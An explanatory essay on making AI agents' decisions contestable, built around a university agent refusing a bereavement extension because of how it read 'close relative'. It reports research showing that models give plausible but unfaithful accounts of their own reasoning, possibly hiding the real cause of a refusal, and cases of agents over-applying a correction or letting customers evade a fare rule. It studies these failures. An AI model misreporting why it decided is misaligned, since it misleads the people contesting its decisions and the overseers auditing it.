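An interpretive record is a stored note of the reading applied, the alternatives rejected, the reason for the choice, and who approved it. Razeghi would also record the assumptions, the evidence, and any remaining disagreement. Aler Tubella and colleagues add the information the system received, the relevant circumstances at the time, and the version of the system that made the decision. The student's record could look like this.

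| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Seven-day extension refused, 4 March |
| Facts accepted | Grandmother died on 2 March; student applied before the deadline |
| Decisive words | "Close relative", extension policy, version 3 |
| Reading applied | Parents, siblings, children and partners |
| Alternative rejected | The same people and grandparents |
| Effect of the alternative | Extension granted in five runs out of five |
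| Reason for the choice | To reserve extensions for the most serious losses |
| Evidence against the choice | The staff bereavement policy includes grandparents |
| Approved by | Head of the student office |
| System | Model and prompt versions, with a copy of the request |
| Grounds for reopening | A conflicting university rule, an earlier decision, or an argument from the policy's purpose |

The student needs much less than this at first. A short notice could read:

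> We have refused your extension. Our policy covers the death of a "close relative", which we currently take to mean a parent, sibling, child or partner. We accept that your grandmother died on 2 March and that you applied in time. If the term included grandparents, you would have received seven days. You can ask us to change this definition by replying to this message. You do not need to send more evidence. A panel that can change both the decision and the definition will reply within two working days. You will not lose marks for lateness while you wait.

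The last sentence matters because an appeal that succeeds after the deadline is of little use. The notice also tells the student not to spend time proving facts the university already accepts, as many people with Robodebts had to do.

People may not read even a notice this short. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network, and 74% skipped its privacy policy. A student who has just been refused an extension has more reason to read than someone signing up for a website, so a smaller share would probably skip the notice. The risk is still a good reason to put the definition and the way to challenge it in the notice, with a link to the full record. Razeghi warns of "false transparency", in which a system produces long explanations that don't help anyone test its assumptions or contest the result. This argument is conceptual,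 and the sample notice would still need testing with students. The university could ask them afterwards what "close relative" meant in the decision and how they would challenge it.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The notice would mislead the student if the agent had refused for another reason. For example, it might have treated the request as suspect because the student had already received two extensions that year. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the decision, and plausible if it sounds reasonable.

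Models' explanations of their own answers are often plausible but not faithful, meaning they don't reflect how the model reached the answer. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which Turpin and colleagues showed that features added to a prompt can bias a model's written reasoning, and Madsen and colleagues found low faithfulness across models. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested explanations on deciding whether two records describe the same thing. The explanations were fluent and easy to produce but relatively unfaithful. They were sometimes even less faithful when the model's answer was wrong, which is when someone disputing a decision most needs the real reason.

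Models are also unreliable at stating what would have changed their answers, according to a 2025 paper by Mayne and colleagues cited in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026). The university should therefore base the notice's sentence about grandparents on the repeated runs, rather than ask the agent whether a broader definition would have helped the student.

Similar runs can check whether an explanation leaves out a reason that affected the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test in which researchers add a detail to a prompt and calculate the correlation between whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the detail. Suppose a detail changes 20 of 100 decisions, and the explanations mention it in 15 of those 20 cases and in 20 of the other 80. The correlation is about 0.42.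 It would be 1 if the explanations mentioned the detail only when it changed the decision, and every time it did. The paper also proposes training models with rewards for explanations that pass this test.

In the student's case, the university could delete the two earlier extensions from the file and run the request again. If the agent then granted it, that would suggest the definition was not the whole reason for the refusal, but a single changed result wouldn't establish this. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit models' self-explanations, partly because seemingly irrelevant changes to a prompt can alter a model's answers. The university would need to repeat the test several times and, for comparison, run the request with an irrelevant detail deleted instead.

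These studies don't test how models interpret an organization's policies, so the size of the problem for an agent like the university's is unknown. The university can rely less on the model's account by having a person choose the definition and writing it into the policy. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an explanation of how a system reached a decision from a justification of the decision under the organization's rules. The student can hold the university to a definition it has adopted, however the model reached its decision.

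### Disputing the definition

The student replies that the staff policy counts grandparents as close relatives and that the extension policy exists to help people who are too upset to work. This reply should be enough to start a review, whether or not it is enough to change the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* distinguishes information sufficient to trigger a review from information sufficient to overturn a decision. If the university required grounds for overturning the decision before it opened a review, the student would have to prove the whole case without knowing the university's answer.

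Dignum and colleagues propose conducting such a dispute formally through argumentation, a branch of logic that works out which claims hold up when arguments conflict. Their list of possible arguments includes factual errors, comparisons with similar people and, most relevant here, "You operationalised the norm incorrectly." A complaint form with a box for this objection would help the student more than one that only accepts new documents.

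In this framework, the university first claims, without giving a reason, that it should refuse the request. The student claims the opposite, which forces the university to give a reason. The university answers that extensions require the death of a close relative and that a grandparent isn't one. The student can then challenge the second point by citing the staff policy. Either side can also rely on facts from the file, such as the date on the death certificate. The dispute ends when one side has no strong enough argument left. If the student wins, the outcome can require the university to act, for example by reconsidering the request.

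The method shows which step the parties disagree about, but it doesn't settle how strong each argument is. Facts from the file normally rank highest and bare claims lowest, and the organization's context determines the order of everything between them. The student's case depends on that order, because someone must decide whether the staff policy outweighs the student office's definition. If the university always ranks its own guidance first, the student will always lose, even if both sides follow the method. Dignum and colleagues allow people to contest an argument's strength and the list of permitted arguments. A panel that didn't choose the original definition should decide those challenges.

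Their paper appeared in a conference track for new ideas. One of its authors, Loizos Michael, has built a prototype arbitrator with another researcher, but the paper reports no trial in which people used it to dispute a decision. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) likewise describes a goal for future systems, in which agents would debate and revise their decisions with people.

The panel should answer the student's main points in writing, even if it keeps the narrower definition. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls for this duty and for a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any changes to the rules. In this case, the panel agrees with the student and adds grandparents to the definition.

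### Scoring how contestable a system is

An organization might want to measure how well its process works before relying on it. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) defines contestability as a property that lets affected people challenge, scrutinize and influence a system's present outcomes or future decisions. That covers both the student's extension and the university's definition of "close relative".

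They also propose a score from 0 to 1. An assessor rates eight properties, divides each rating by its maximum, multiplies it by a weight and adds the results.

| Property | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 |
| Traceability | 0.12 |
| Safeguards for people who complain | 0.12 |
| Adapting after challenges | 0.10 |
| Audits | 0.10 |
| Ease of contesting | 0.07 |
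| Quality of explanations | 0.07 |

Their main example is a system that helps hospital doctors read chest X-rays. Patients have no formal way to appeal, and nobody tells them they have a right to contest the result. The system still scores 0.551 because the scale also counts features such as the heatmaps it shows doctors. The researchers estimate that the most feasible improvements would raise the score to 0.622. Making the process easier to use contributes only 0.021 of that increase.

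The score could serve as a checklist, but the total may not reveal that the people affected have no way to challenge a decision. None of the eight properties covers whether the system discloses how it interpreted a rule, so an agent could score well without telling the student what it took "close relative" to mean. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the score relies on subjective assessments, and they don't test whether people win justified challenges more often against systems with higher scores. The university could directly measure how often justified challenges succeed by giving volunteers a set of wrong refusals and counting how many they get reversed.

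### Applying the ruling to other students

The panel's ruling corrects only one case until the agent applies the new definition to everyone. Dignum and colleagues associate appeals with changes to single decisions and audits with changes to the system, but an appeal about what a rule means should be able to change both.

The simplest method is to amend the policy. Cao shows how the maintainers of the airline benchmark instead corrected two tasks that both depended on whether a passenger with a basic economy ticket could upgrade the cabin and then change the flight. They made the answer yes in one task and no in the other, and left the policy unchanged. One clarifying sentence in the policy would have settled both.

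An agent can also store corrections and look them up later. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated airline requests for which the written policy differed from what the company supposedly wanted. After the agent failed a task, a simulated developer gave it feedback, and the agent then tried related tasks. The results below are for an agent using Gemini 3 Pro.

| Feedback | Success on related tasks | Success on all four attempts |
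|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% |
| Pass or fail | 31% | 0% |
| What the agent should have done | 74% | 48% |
| An exact clarification of the rule, written by a person | 90% | 87% |

The panel should therefore tell the agent which word it misread, as well as the result of the appeal. If the agent learns only that this student should have received an extension, it may not work out which word that was. The exact clarification was also much more reliable over repeated attempts, which is a reason to amend the policy rather than leave the agent to infer the correct reading from the result.

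In the experiment, the agent applied one correction too broadly. The written policy allowed insured passengers a refund if they cancelled for "health or weather reasons". After feedback that other reasons could qualify, the agent refunded an ineligible passenger who had cancelled by choice. A further correction taught it to distinguish unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones. The university's agent could make a similar mistake by generalizing from grandparents to every cousin, so staff should test the amended policy on old requests before it takes effect.

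Each airline request in the benchmark came with a correct answer, and the developer giving feedback was trustworthy. Students and universities may disagree about the right answer, and a student has an interest in the outcome, so an agent should not change its definition just because a student tells it to in a conversation.

An agent could also reason from a general framework of arguments that people can edit. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) reports a medical case study in which the system recommended a suitable treatment but misranked the unsuitable ones. The researchers corrected the recommendations by adjusting the scores of one treatment option and clarifying two descriptions in the general framework. Changes to the framework can also affect later patients, so they need the same testing as an amended policy.

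Students whom the university refused before the ruling are easier to overlook, but the university can use the interpretive records to find them. It can search for refusals that depended on the meaning of "close relative", pick out those involving grandparents, and check whether each student met the other conditions. It can then contact those who did and remove any penalties for lateness, without waiting for them to complain. If it reruns old requests, it should use the version of the agent that made the original decisions and change only the definition, because a newer model might itself produce a different result. Publishing the ruling would also let later students cite it, as users of Meta's platforms can cite the Oversight Board's decisions.

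### Comment before the agent starts work

Someone could have raised the student's argument about the staff policy before the agent handled its first request. The university could have published its proposed definition for comment, with examples such as a grandparent, a stepfather and an aunt who raised the student.

In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgment to set how many hours of home care people with disabilities received. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new method because the challengers were likely to show that the department had not given the public notice state law requires when an agency adopts a rule. They didn't have to prove that the algorithm had miscalculated anyone's care. That law binds state agencies, so a private company adopting an agent would usually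 have no such duty.

Comments are most useful on the step that turns general words into a specific test. Aler Tubella and colleagues illustrate this step with Lufthansa, whose automated pricing raised fares by up to 30% after a competitor went bankrupt. Germany's competition authority investigated and cleared the airline, partly because its prices were comparable to those of earlier years. The researchers suggest that a company could define "comparable" as within 30% of the five-year average for the same route, day and price tier. They recommend consulting users and regulators on such definitions where possible. A passenger might question the 30% limit, because the increase that prompted the complaints was about that size.

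Few students will comment on a policy they don't yet need, so the university should also ask people likely to see the problem, such as student advisers. Simulated students can't replace them. Dong and colleagues, whose DELTA measure can use simulated raters to find unclear wording, warn that such raters could make it look as if people had been consulted on a policy when nobody had.

Publishing definitions may also help people who want to exploit them. Cao found that some agents let airline customers get around a ban on changing basic economy flights by cancelling and rebooking, and acknowledges that a list of ambiguities could in principle help people find such gaps in real policies. Closing the gaps is a better remedy than hiding them, because customers can discover and use them even if the airline publishes nothing. A student who falsely reports a grandparent's death to the university is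 lying about a fact, so asking for evidence is a better safeguard than hiding the definition of "close relative". The university has a better reason to keep its fraud checks secret, such as the number of requests that triggers an investigation, because a student could use that number to avoid detection.

Some organizations will prefer to leave the wording of their rules vague. The university may want staff to have room to help a student raised by an aunt, which a fixed list of relatives would prevent. It could publish the list as the normal rule, state that staff may make exceptions, and give examples of past exceptions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest having a model compare a new case with such examples instead of applying a fixed definition. Students could then argue that their case resembles one the university accepted.

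Vague wording can also lead to disputes. Dong and colleagues cite work by Hall and Paschal (2026) on contracts in prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the wording determines who gets paid. A language model scored how clear each contract was. Between a contract that people later disputed and one that they didn't, the model would rate the disputed one as less clear about 75% of the time. A university could use a similar score to decide which clauses to clarify first, although Hall and Paschal designed theirs for a single kind of contract.

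An organization may also prefer to keep a rule vague because a published definition would oblige it to grant more requests. Better design can't remove that motive. Even if the university keeps records, tests alternatives and convenes panels, it can still send the student a one-line refusal unless a law or regulator requires disclosure.
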